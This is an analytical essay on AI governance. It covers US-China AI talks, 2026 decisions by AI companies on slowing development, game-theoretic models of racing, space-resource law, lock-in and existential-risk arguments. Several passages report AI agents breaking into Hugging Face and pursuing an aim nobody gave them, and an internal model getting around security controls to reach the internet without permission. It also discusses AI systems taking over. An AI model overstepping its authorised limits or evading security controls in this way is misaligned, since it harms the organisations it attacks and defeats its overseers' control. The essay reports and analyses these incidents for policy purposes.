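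The study is weak evidence of what real leaders would do. Its states were fictional, its rules rewarded winning, and nobody would die if a model chose badly. Some instructions also encouraged an attack, for example by telling a player that "this opportunity may not come again". Humans did not play the same games, so we cannot tell how much of the aggression came from the models and how much from the rules. The same three models played all 21 games, so the results should not be treated as evidence from 21 independent leaders.

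Kennedy and Khrushchev, by contrast, both made concessions in 1962, when each had good reason to fear for his country. Payne suggests that models may lack this fear. He also considers that the human record may look so good only because there have been few nuclear crises and none happened to go wrong. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. But it gives governments already exploring the use of such models to analyse crises a reason for caution, since a model that seems restrained in one test may behave very differently when the scenario includes a deadline.

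### American and Chinese talks since September 2026

The United States and China have begun to address the risk of misunderstanding. At the end of a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel to communicate about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical apart from the name. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using a term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence", and China's State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording.

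The agreement left most practical questions open. According to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, the White House gave no start date for the channel and did not explain which incidents would count or what information the two countries would share.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described incidents that the two countries might report to each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on physical or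 economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that both leaders should quickly be told about an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

The latest public account comes from the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report of 11 November by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the dialogue now exists and that the United States and China are still establishing the channel. He also expects them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The two governments had planned another round of talks for November, but it is unclear whether it had taken place by the 11th.

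A working channel would be most useful after an accident. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. But Beijing might doubt the warning, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. Records of what the agents did would be more convincing than a denial, but they might reveal how the company's models work. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two countries protect such information.

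The commitment problem is harder, and nothing the two governments have announced would bind the one that reached superintelligence first. Delaney suggests that the United States could build a rule into its AI systems against helping to overthrow foreign governments, including a duty to block any attempt to create a system without the rule. China would need a way to verify this, and Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

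## The 2026 decisions on whether to slow AI development

AI companies face a commitment problem much like the one between governments. In 2026, several of their leaders said that AI might soon escape human control, and some added that no company could safely slow down alone. This suggests an objection to the argument about societal decisions, which is that better forecasts or advice would change little if the people in charge already understand the danger and race because their rivals would otherwise overtake them. The problem would then be their incentives. The leaders' decisions that year are a way to test this objection.

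### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop AI development four weeks later.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The version that took effect on 24 February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains no such general promise. Anthropic attributes this change to a "collective action problem". If one careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and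 the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

In a post on the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. The company often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. The federal government had made little progress on AI safety, and some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

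The new policy still promises to delay in two cases. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, it will wait until it has contained the risk or lost its lead. It will also wait if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither applies when a rival is close behind and at least one competitor is careless, the case that worries people most.

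The situation Anthropic feared had not arisen, so it could have kept the old pledge until a careless rival actually forced the choice. It acted early because it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels, and a company that drops a pledge on the first day it becomes hard to keep looks worse than one that drops it in advance. Anthropic can easily change the wording back, since it issued four more versions of the policy by 8 July and the latest still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Trust is harder to restore, because rivals and governments have now seen how long such a pledge lasts.

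### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, another internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models, which it said hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

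These decisions count against the strongest version of the incentives objection, because OpenAI stopped while its rivals were free to continue. But it did so after its own systems had misbehaved, when another incident could have driven away customers or brought in regulators. Anthropic's old pledge was meant to apply before anything had gone wrong.

### Agreement in September and a voluntary accord

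On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed slower development, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, a step it could take alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

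In theory, each company could have slowed down that day. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list obstacles including domestic and foreign competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from Donald Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, though OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while it worked on safety.

Others rejected a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had implied the industry did not need one. Meta had delayed its own model, Muse, over safety and security concerns, so he apparently trusted companies to decide when to wait. Trump's government did not want to lose its lead over China. At the United Nations later that month, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, a day after 22 countries had declared that AI must stay under human control, according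 to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted governments to license AI companies and halt recursive self-improvement.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside evaluator and make a board committee responsible for the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and the leaders of Microsoft and several other companies attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord*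 notes that the agreement creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method.

None of the four layers of control requires anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could still make a later slowdown easier, because outside evaluators might give each company better evidence of what the others are doing.

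The government had already weakened a firmer measure that year. A draft executive order in May would have given it 90 days to examine the most powerful models. After the industry objected, Trump signed an order that allowed 30, according to PPC Land. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the signed order as an important step, Fortune (2026) reports. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, a former US attorney, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Mint quotes its task as developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". Such plans would have helped the British government in February 2020, but they do not cover how fast companies may create a threat.

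### Two announcements in November

Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the proposal to deter rivals by sabotage, is now Meta's chief AI officer. On 22 November he wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people's actions over the next year would have great consequences. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits, or of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

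The immediate cause was a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 problem about prime numbers. Nobody had checked the proof when Wang wrote, Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. But Wang took the claim to show that machines were becoming smarter than the best human experts, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*. He also cited progress in coding and hacking, for which there was better evidence.

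Wang criticised the "lazy thinking" that treats superintelligence as inevitable, and urged the industry to act differently. But the statistician Will Fithian, quoted by Common Dreams, observed that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. In a second post, reproduced in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang said that Zuckerberg had asked all laboratories, including Meta's own, to use "the vast majority" of their computing power to serve customers instead of improving AI with AI. This could be a meaningful limit, but outsiders could not check it without a specific figure, and serving customers is also how AI companies earn money.

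Eight days later, Anthropic took a more definite step by moving the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that it would lengthen if he was dissatisfied with progress by January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on better models. That is a short time to find hidden faults, less than half the 30 days that the company's February policy gives outside reviewers to comment on a risk report.

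Smaller research projects are continuing during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering only 11 days earlier. A company that cared only about winning the race would be unlikely to postpone its next product at that point, unless it expected to lose very little by waiting.

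Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards before it crosses each threshold. They also wanted common standards, so companies that take more time over safety do not lose out to faster competitors.

### A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt

Whether better information could have changed these decisions depends on what a developer gains by racing. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each hold back or race. The following numbers are hypothetical, and A's result comes first. In a prisoner's dilemma, each gains by racing whatever the other does:

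| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| A races | 40, 0 | 10, 10 |

If B holds back, A gets 40 by racing and 30 by holding back. If B races, A gets 10 by racing and nothing by holding back. B is in the same position, so both race and get 10 each, although each would get 30 if both held back. Knowing more about B's plans would not help A, because A does better by racing either way.

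These numbers leave out the danger of AI itself. Suppose that if anyone races, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both developers with −60. For A, racing alone is then worth:

**0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × (−60) = 20**

The same adjustment to the other results produces a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all work together:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
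| A holds back | 30, 30 | −12, 20 |
| A races | 20, −12 | −4, −4 |

Each developer now prefers to hold back if the other does, because 30 is better than 20. If the other races, it still prefers to race, because −4 is better than −12. The outcome therefore depends on trust. A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 44% likely to do the same. Trust becomes harder with more developers. If A had five rivals, acting independently, and a single one racing would be enough to spoil the result, A would need to be about 85% sure of each of them.

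The tables differ only in the danger, so better information about it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. With these numbers, the game changes when the developers believe the chance of catastrophe is above 10%. If they thought the catastrophe much worse, at −960, a 1% chance would be enough. This works only for harms the developers would suffer themselves. A company might lose little if its agents attacked someone else's hospital, so that danger alone might not change its choice unless the law made it pay.

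In this model, A does not stop alone however great the danger is, because B would cause the catastrophe anyway. Anthropic made a similar argument for dropping its pledge. The conclusion would change if A's withdrawal made a catastrophe much less likely, for example because B was only copying A's discoveries.

### Which game the developers seem to be playing

Anthropic's stated position fits a stag hunt. The company promises to delay when it is far ahead or when all its competitors are careful, and in a prisoner's dilemma it would be tempted to race in both cases. OpenAI's request for common standards fits too, since such standards would protect it from being the only company to hold back.

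Public statements are weak evidence, though, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also praise restraint, since it would gain if its rivals believed it and slowed down. The pauses are better evidence because they required some sacrifice. OpenAI paused in response to trouble in its own systems, while Anthropic's November delay had no such cause. But that delay lasted six weeks, which may be too short for a rival to catch up, so it does not show what Anthropic would do if waiting meant losing its lead.

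Zuckerberg's view may reflect a different estimate of the danger. Someone who thinks a company's own controls make a catastrophe very unlikely would still see the situation as the first table describes it, and evidence about how well those controls work could change their mind. Trump is mainly concerned about China, and he seems to fear losing the race more than the race itself. But he agreed to talks with China in September, so he does not treat the two countries' interests as completely opposed.

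This disagreement matters because a single developer can undo the trust of all the others. If developer B sees a prisoner's dilemma, it will race whatever developer A does. A may see a stag hunt and want to hold back, but it will race too once it knows B's view.

Amodei proposes legislation, arguing that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law". He wants the government or licensed auditors to test models and have the power to block dangerous ones. In the first table, a penalty of more than 10 for any developer that raced would make holding back the better choice whatever the other did. In a stag hunt, a law would also help by assuring each company that its rivals had to hold back. But it would have to take effect in time, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole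 day to say hello to another tree. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue unless the two governments made an agreement.

Companies might manage some restraint without a law, because they face the same choice with each new model. Even in the prisoner's dilemma above, two developers can keep holding back if each would respond to a betrayal by racing from then on. This works if each round matters at least a third as much to them as the one before. Each must also be able to see what the other is doing, which is one purpose of putting independent evaluators inside the companies. A fast intelligence explosion would weaken the arrangement, since a developer that expected to win outright in the current round would have little reason to fear retaliation in the next.

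The objection is therefore partly right, because incentives explain why the leading companies agreed in September that AI should slow down and then did not slow down together. But judgement still matters, because a company's incentives depend on what it believes about the danger and about its rivals. Anthropic gave up its pledge because of a forecast about competitors and because its tests could not show how dangerous its models were. Better tests, with results that rivals and governments could check, might have weakened both reasons. Private advice to each company would help much less, since each company needs to know that its rivals have seen the same evidence and believe it.

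### The cost of waiting

A slowdown can also be a mistake, and one that can't be fully undone. Supporters of rapid development expect AI to help cure diseases, deal with climate change and make scarce goods plentiful. If they are right, a slowdown could mean that some people die waiting for cures that would otherwise have reached them in time.

To estimate roughly how much harm a delay might do, suppose that advanced AI would save a million lives a year. If a delay postponed all of that benefit by six weeks, about 115,000 people would die who could have been saved. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 70,000. The million lives are a guess, but if the true figure were ten times higher, a reduction of about 1 in 7,000 would be enough.

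It is less certain that a delay would reduce the risk at all. Suppose a careful developer's next model carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's carries 20%, and that the rival has a 10% chance of finishing first. The total risk is 6.5%. If the careful developer spends six more weeks on safety and lowers its own figure to 4%, the total falls to 5.6%. But if the delay raises the rival's chance of finishing first above about 16%, the total will be higher than it was at the start. (These figures are hypothetical as well.)

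A pause therefore makes most sense for a developer with a comfortable lead and useful work to do in the meantime. Anthropic says it is moving dozens of engineers to security and safety work, and will eventually move more than a hundred others. It also says it has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed how much these measures reduce the risk.

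A joint pause would avoid much of the danger of helping a careless rival. Fithian proposes an immediate stop to training new frontier models and negotiations with China to make the halt international. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. Critics reply that China might win the race if the United States stopped. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs a safety start-up, says China also worries about existential risk and that it is too early to give up on an agreement.

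Governments can end a joint pause if it proves unnecessary, but they may be unable to repair the harm from a model they should have stopped. This favours waiting when the evidence is evenly balanced. It does not determine whether a company should pause alone, because a careless developer might then reach superintelligence first, and the harm from that could be just as permanent.

### A proposal to test what decision-makers understand

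An August 2026 proposal concerns the people who approve these decisions. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that safety documents no longer prove that anyone understands the system they describe, because developers are in a hurry and AI increasingly writes documents that look coherent even if no human has thought them through.

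They would require each decision-maker to produce a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the person claims to understand enough to make a particular decision. The person would have to show that they understand the system and its surroundings, the argument that the system is safe, the decision itself, and why they framed the decision as they did. The person would need to explain each of these, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and revise their view. The person would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

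This method might have helped OpenAI in July, when the leaders of its incident response restarted the tests without realising how important the agents' message board was. Asking what the agents would do if they got the service back could have shown them what they had missed. The method is untested in practice. Barrett and colleagues tried it on a fictional robotics company and on a well-known argument that superintelligence would kill everyone. They also wrote questions for the decision-makers, but nobody has had to answer them yet.

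Such a test would leave the incentive to race in place, and a chief executive could pass it and still decide to race. But it would leave a record of what the executive knew at the time. If rival companies in a stag hunt were willing to show each other these records, they could use them as evidence of one another's caution.

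## The Outer Space Treaty and decisions that cannot be undone

An existential catastrophe, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny, does not have to kill anyone, although a race to build superintelligence could end in a disaster that does. The rules on who may own things in space could contribute to such a catastrophe if they let a single government or company gain permanent control of nearly everything that future people could use. Few people would suffer today if governments got these rules wrong, but the effects might last as long as civilisation does.

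### What governments agreed in 1967

The Outer Space Treaty took effect in October 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union were racing to the Moon and neither could be sure of winning. More than 110 countries have joined it, including all the main space powers. It lets every country explore and use space, but none may claim the Moon or any other celestial body as territory. It also bans putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Each government must authorise and supervise what its companies do in space.

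The treaty does not settle whether someone who digs up ice or metal in space owns it. One view is that mining resembles fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the ocean but a crew owns its catch. The other view is that a company that removes the valuable part of an asteroid has in effect taken the asteroid. The Moon Agreement of 1979 addressed the question by declaring the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined it. Since 2015, the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed laws that let companies own what they extract.

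No one has ever amended the treaty. It was probably easy to keep because nobody could make money from mining in space and governments with opposite views on ownership could all claim to obey it. An amendment also binds only the countries that accept it, so one that the leading space powers rejected would achieve little.

Leaving the question open was reasonable in 1967, and governments have since had almost sixty years to answer it. The delay becomes dangerous only if someone can suddenly exploit the gap in the treaty before governments close it.

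### How an early lead could become permanent

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could bring this about. Human labour is the main limit on how fast industry can grow, and AI and robots could remove it. Factories that build more factories might then double their output every few years, or even every few months. Industry on Earth would eventually run short of energy and room, but there is far more of both in space. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. (The paper gives "two-billionths", which is about four times too high.)

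Russia increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and it is still powerful today largely thanks to that land. A country or company that took the best resources in space could likewise turn a temporary lead in technology into a lasting lead in wealth, but without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer.

A simple calculation shows why the speed of growth matters. Suppose two countries build industry in space at the same rate, and one starts a year earlier. When the second country starts, the first is ahead by a factor of:

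**2^(head start / doubling time)**

If both then keep growing at this rate until they have claimed everything within reach, they will divide it in that ratio.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage after a one-year head start | Leader's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.3x | 56% |
| 1 year | 2x | 67% |
| 3 months | 16x | 94% |

(The doubling times are examples.) At the growth rates of ordinary economies, a head start of one year would hardly matter.

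The leader would also have a physical advantage, because it would already have factories in space while followers would still have to lift equipment out of Earth's gravity. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the same pattern could extend to other stars. They estimate that sending a one-kilogram probe at 99% of the speed of light to each of ten billion galaxies would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. They suspect that a settled star system would be easy to defend, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances and defenders could destroy fast ships with clouds of dust. If so, the first division of the stars might last indefinitely. They say they know of no standard study of the question, so this is the most speculative step in their argument.

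Early claims to territory have not always lasted. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to split the newly discovered lands outside Europe, but other countries built ships and ignored the agreement. An early claim lasts only if rivals cannot catch up or cannot take it back. A country that led in space would still have cities and launch sites on Earth that its rivals could threaten.

### American dominance in launching rockets

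The United States is best placed to gain such a lead. In a podcast episode of 10 November 2026, Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, and Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow there, discussed why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its very large Starship rocket is in service (Forethought, 2026). Forethought is the research organisation that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper.

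They also discussed whether the United States could use this lead to "pull up the ladder" and keep its rivals out of space. Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system, would include interceptors in orbit. Interceptors that can destroy a climbing missile could presumably also destroy a rocket carrying satellites. The 1967 treaty does not forbid these interceptors, since they are not weapons of mass destruction. China and Russia have proposed a treaty against placing any weapons in space, but News India Times' *At UNGA, India reaffirms support for a legally binding treaty* (2026) describes a long stalemate over it. The United States and several allies object that nobody could verify compliance and that the draft does not cover missiles fired at satellites from the ground.

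Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to shut others out of space but to refrain from using it. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. A working missile shield would also weaken nuclear deterrence, so a rival might attack before it was complete. The same commitment problem could make states sabotage one another's AI projects.

Other countries can erode a 99% share of launches by learning to build better rockets. The lead would be much harder to reverse if the leader used those years to set up mines and factories that no longer needed supplies from Earth, because matching its rockets might then not be enough for rivals to catch up. Forethought lists this self-sufficient industry among the advantages of moving first, along with scarce orbital positions and more chances to learn from mistakes.

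### Whether a new agreement is coming

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025 that countries would probably make major new agreements on space by around 2027, which would offer a rare chance to set rules before AI made them urgent. They based the date on plans for UNISPACE IV, a United Nations conference. Negotiations are under way, but they are slower and less ambitious than MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted.

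The UN's space committee (COPUOS) set up a working group on space resources in 2022. Modern Diplomacy's *Space Resources 2024* (2024) reports that the group's five-year mandate included possible new international instruments. The group is drafting recommended principles instead of a treaty. A draft preamble from UNOOSA, the UN's office for space affairs, includes a sentence that would deny the principles any legal force, though the sentence is still in brackets. COPUOS's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* reports general agreement on the ideas in the headings and presents members' own wording separately at the end.

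The question left open in 1967 is still in dispute. The October 2025 draft contained a possible clause under which extracting resources would not in itself count as national appropriation. *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), by Space Renaissance International, which observes the committee, lists this clause among the proposals on which there is no common understanding. In April 2026 the group planned up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September, and hoped for consensus by 2027, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

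Its parent committee is struggling to make decisions, which require the agreement of all 110 members. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) describes a June session that ended without an agreed report or an agenda for 2027. Members argued over whether documents should use the term "developing countries", and the UN's shortage of money cut the session by a day. They also failed to agree on holding UNISPACE IV in 2027, although many supported it and Austria offered a large contribution. UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV negotiating document* lists space resources as a theme and 12 to 23 July 2027 as possible dates. According to a United Nations transcript (2026), the chair proposed settling the matter by a silence procedure, under which a decision passes unless someone objects before a deadline. It is unclear whether that worked.

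The most likely result is therefore a set of voluntary principles, which may still leave ownership unsettled. Even these could matter, since the 1967 treaty grew out of a non-binding UN declaration from 1963. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest rules that would require governments to give up very little today. For example, restrictions on claiming resources could begin only when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's, and missions beyond the Solar System could require broad international consent. Governments may accept such limits more readily while none knows who will lead, as in 1967, and they could relax the rules later if the rules proved unnecessary.

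### What could make a regime permanent

An unequal division of space would matter less if the winners could later lose their share. Lock-in is when a state of affairs becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Until now, political systems have always changed eventually, because leaders died, supporters changed sides or stronger rivals appeared. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove these causes of change. They think it would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and build institutions that pursue them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They do not claim that anyone will do this, or that the values would be bad.

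Constitutions and scriptures last for centuries because people can copy them exactly, but each generation interprets the words differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime could store and copy AI systems in the same way. The regime would then preserve the system that interprets its values as well as the text that states them.

Computers can also correct damage by comparing copies. Suppose a regime keeps 21 copies of such a system, each with a 1% chance of corruption in any year, and once a year replaces any that differ from the majority. The chance that most of them would go wrong in the same year, even once in a million years, is less than one in ten billion. (This is a hypothetical example, and it assumes that the copies fail independently. A flaw in the original would be in all of them.)

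The regime would also need obedience. Robots and AI systems that obeyed only the ruler could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, and AI surveillance could find opponents before they organised.

A rival state could still defeat such a regime or give its people an example to follow. Global lock-in therefore requires either that one power become stronger than all the others combined or that the main powers agree on a common government. One power could gain that strength through an overwhelming lead in space industry. AI might also let states make treaties that machines enforce, which could help prevent war but could also keep binding the parties after all of them regret the terms.

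### Regimes that expected to last

Many rulers have wrongly believed that their systems would be permanent:

| Regime | What its leaders expected | What happened | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin dynasty in China | Ten thousand generations of emperors | It fell after 15 years | A struggle over the succession, and rebellion |
| Nazi Germany | A thousand-year empire | It fell after 12 years | Defeat by other states |
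| East Germany | In January 1989, that the Berlin Wall could stand for another 50 or 100 years | The Wall opened ten months later | Mass protest, border guards who gave way, and the loss of Soviet support |

These failures are good evidence that a ruler's confidence should count for very little. They are weaker evidence about regimes with advanced AI, because each regime fell for a reason that AI might remove. If an emperor left his decisions to a stored AI system, there would be no succession to fight over, and automated guards would not open a gate because a crowd shouted at them. These are also cases of spectacular failure, whereas the Catholic Church and the Japanese monarchy have lasted far more than a thousand years, though both have changed a great deal.

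A better reason for doubt is that lock-in needs extremely reliable AI, which nobody can build yet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were nearly all copies of one model and pursued an aim that their developer had not given them. A dictator whose AI army behaved like that would be in constant danger. But this is only partly reassuring, because if the dictator lost control of the army, the AI systems themselves might take over, and ordinary people would be no better off.

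Nobody can show in advance that a regime would stay stable for millions of years, but the argument about societal decisions requires much less. A regime that lasted a few centuries might still decide how people divided the resources of space, and later generations might be unable to undo that division.

### Outcomes between catastrophe and success

The division of space also raises a problem with the idea of existential catastrophe. Bostrom's Maxipok rule tells people to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Against Maxipok*, a 2026 Forethought essay, argues that this is the wrong aim. The rule makes most sense if nearly all possible futures are either almost worthless or almost as good as possible. If many futures lie in between, and people can affect which of them becomes permanent, preventing catastrophe is only part of the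 task.

Resources in space show how a future could lie in between. Suppose that several groups divide them, that only some of the groups use their share well, and that the resulting future is worth 60% of the best possible one. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of extinction first. Lowering that chance to 4% would add 0.6 points to the expected value of the future. Raising the value of the surviving future from 60 to 70 would add 9.5 points, although neither 60 nor 70 counts as an existential catastrophe. (All these numbers are hypothetical.)

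The same example shows that any threshold for catastrophe is somewhat arbitrary. A fall from 100 to 60 would not count as losing "most" of the future, but a much smaller further fall, from 60 to 45, would count as a catastrophe because it would bring the total loss to more than half.

Defenders of Maxipok reply that extinction is certain to be permanent, while an improvement in laws or values may disappear within a generation. They also argue that it is easier to agree that extinction would be bad than to agree on which values should shape the distant future, and that people who try to lock in the right values may choose badly. Finally, they point out that Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle.

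These are strong reasons to prioritize preventing extinction over pursuing a vague hope of improvement. They are weaker when the alternative is to influence a specific choice that may last, such as a rule on who owns asteroids. Someone who asked only whether that rule could cause an existential catastrophe might ignore it, although it could permanently change how good the future is.

### Whether later risks would fall

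The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that existential risk may be high but questions the value of reducing it now. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he argues that this value is astronomically large only if risk later falls to a very low level and stays there.

His simplest model explains why. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the expected value of the future is:

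***v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v* × (1 − *r*) / *r***

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to four centuries' worth of value. Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, and later risks stay the same. They add *f* × *r* to the chance of surviving this century, and surviving it is worth *v* / *r* on average. The gain is:

***f* × *r* × *v* / *r* = *f* × *v***

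The risk *r* cancels out, so removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value, however high *r* was. The gain is limited because humanity would soon face the same risk again.

The result changes completely if later risk falls. The next table gives the gain from lowering this century's risk from 20% to 18%, and its figures are examples:

| Risk after this century | Gain, in centuries of value |
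|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 0.1 |
| Falls to 1% | 2 |
| Falls to 0.1% | 20 |
| Stays at 20% for 19 more centuries, then falls to 0.1% | 0.4 |

The last row shows that humanity will probably not survive a long dangerous period, even if the risk eventually falls.

Rising wealth is one reason to expect risk to fall. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that richer societies spend more on safety and fight fewer wars, and AI could make everyone much richer. But they also expect the same rapid technological progress to raise the yearly risk of catastrophe for many years, and it is a guess that wealth would eventually reduce the risk much more than technology increases it.

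Settlements around distant stars might help too, because no single war or epidemic could reach them all. They would offer less protection from a misaligned AI that could travel as well as people can. Lock-in is a third possibility. A stable world government could enforce a ban on dangerous technologies for a very long time, but if its values were bad, nobody could correct them.

Thorstad's argument also does not undermine the ordinary case for caution. Even in his least favourable model, lowering this century's risk by two percentage points is worth a tenth of everything people would experience in a century, which would justify a very large effort.

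In the model with a constant 20% risk per century, halving the risk for this century alone raises the expected value of the future from four centuries' worth to four and a half. Halving it in every century raises that value to nine, a gain ten times as large. So if risk does not fall by itself, a lasting improvement in how institutions make decisions is worth much more than getting through one emergency.

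## The proposal to leave the hardest decisions to AI advisers

If a lasting improvement in decision-making is worth so much, AI is the obvious place to look for one. A helpful superintelligence could presumably draft a better space treaty than any committee of diplomats, and find defences against mirror bacteria that no biologist has thought of. So perhaps people should defer such decisions, which means leaving them to later people who will have better AI advice.

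The strongest argument for deferral is that work on other problems now makes no difference, whether or not the first superintelligence is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers or users intend. If it is misaligned, it will take over, and any rules we have made on matters such as asteroid mining will no longer apply. If it is aligned, its developers or users can ask it to solve the remaining problems, and it will do so faster and better than anyone alive today. According to this argument, people who worry about advanced AI should therefore work only on alignment.

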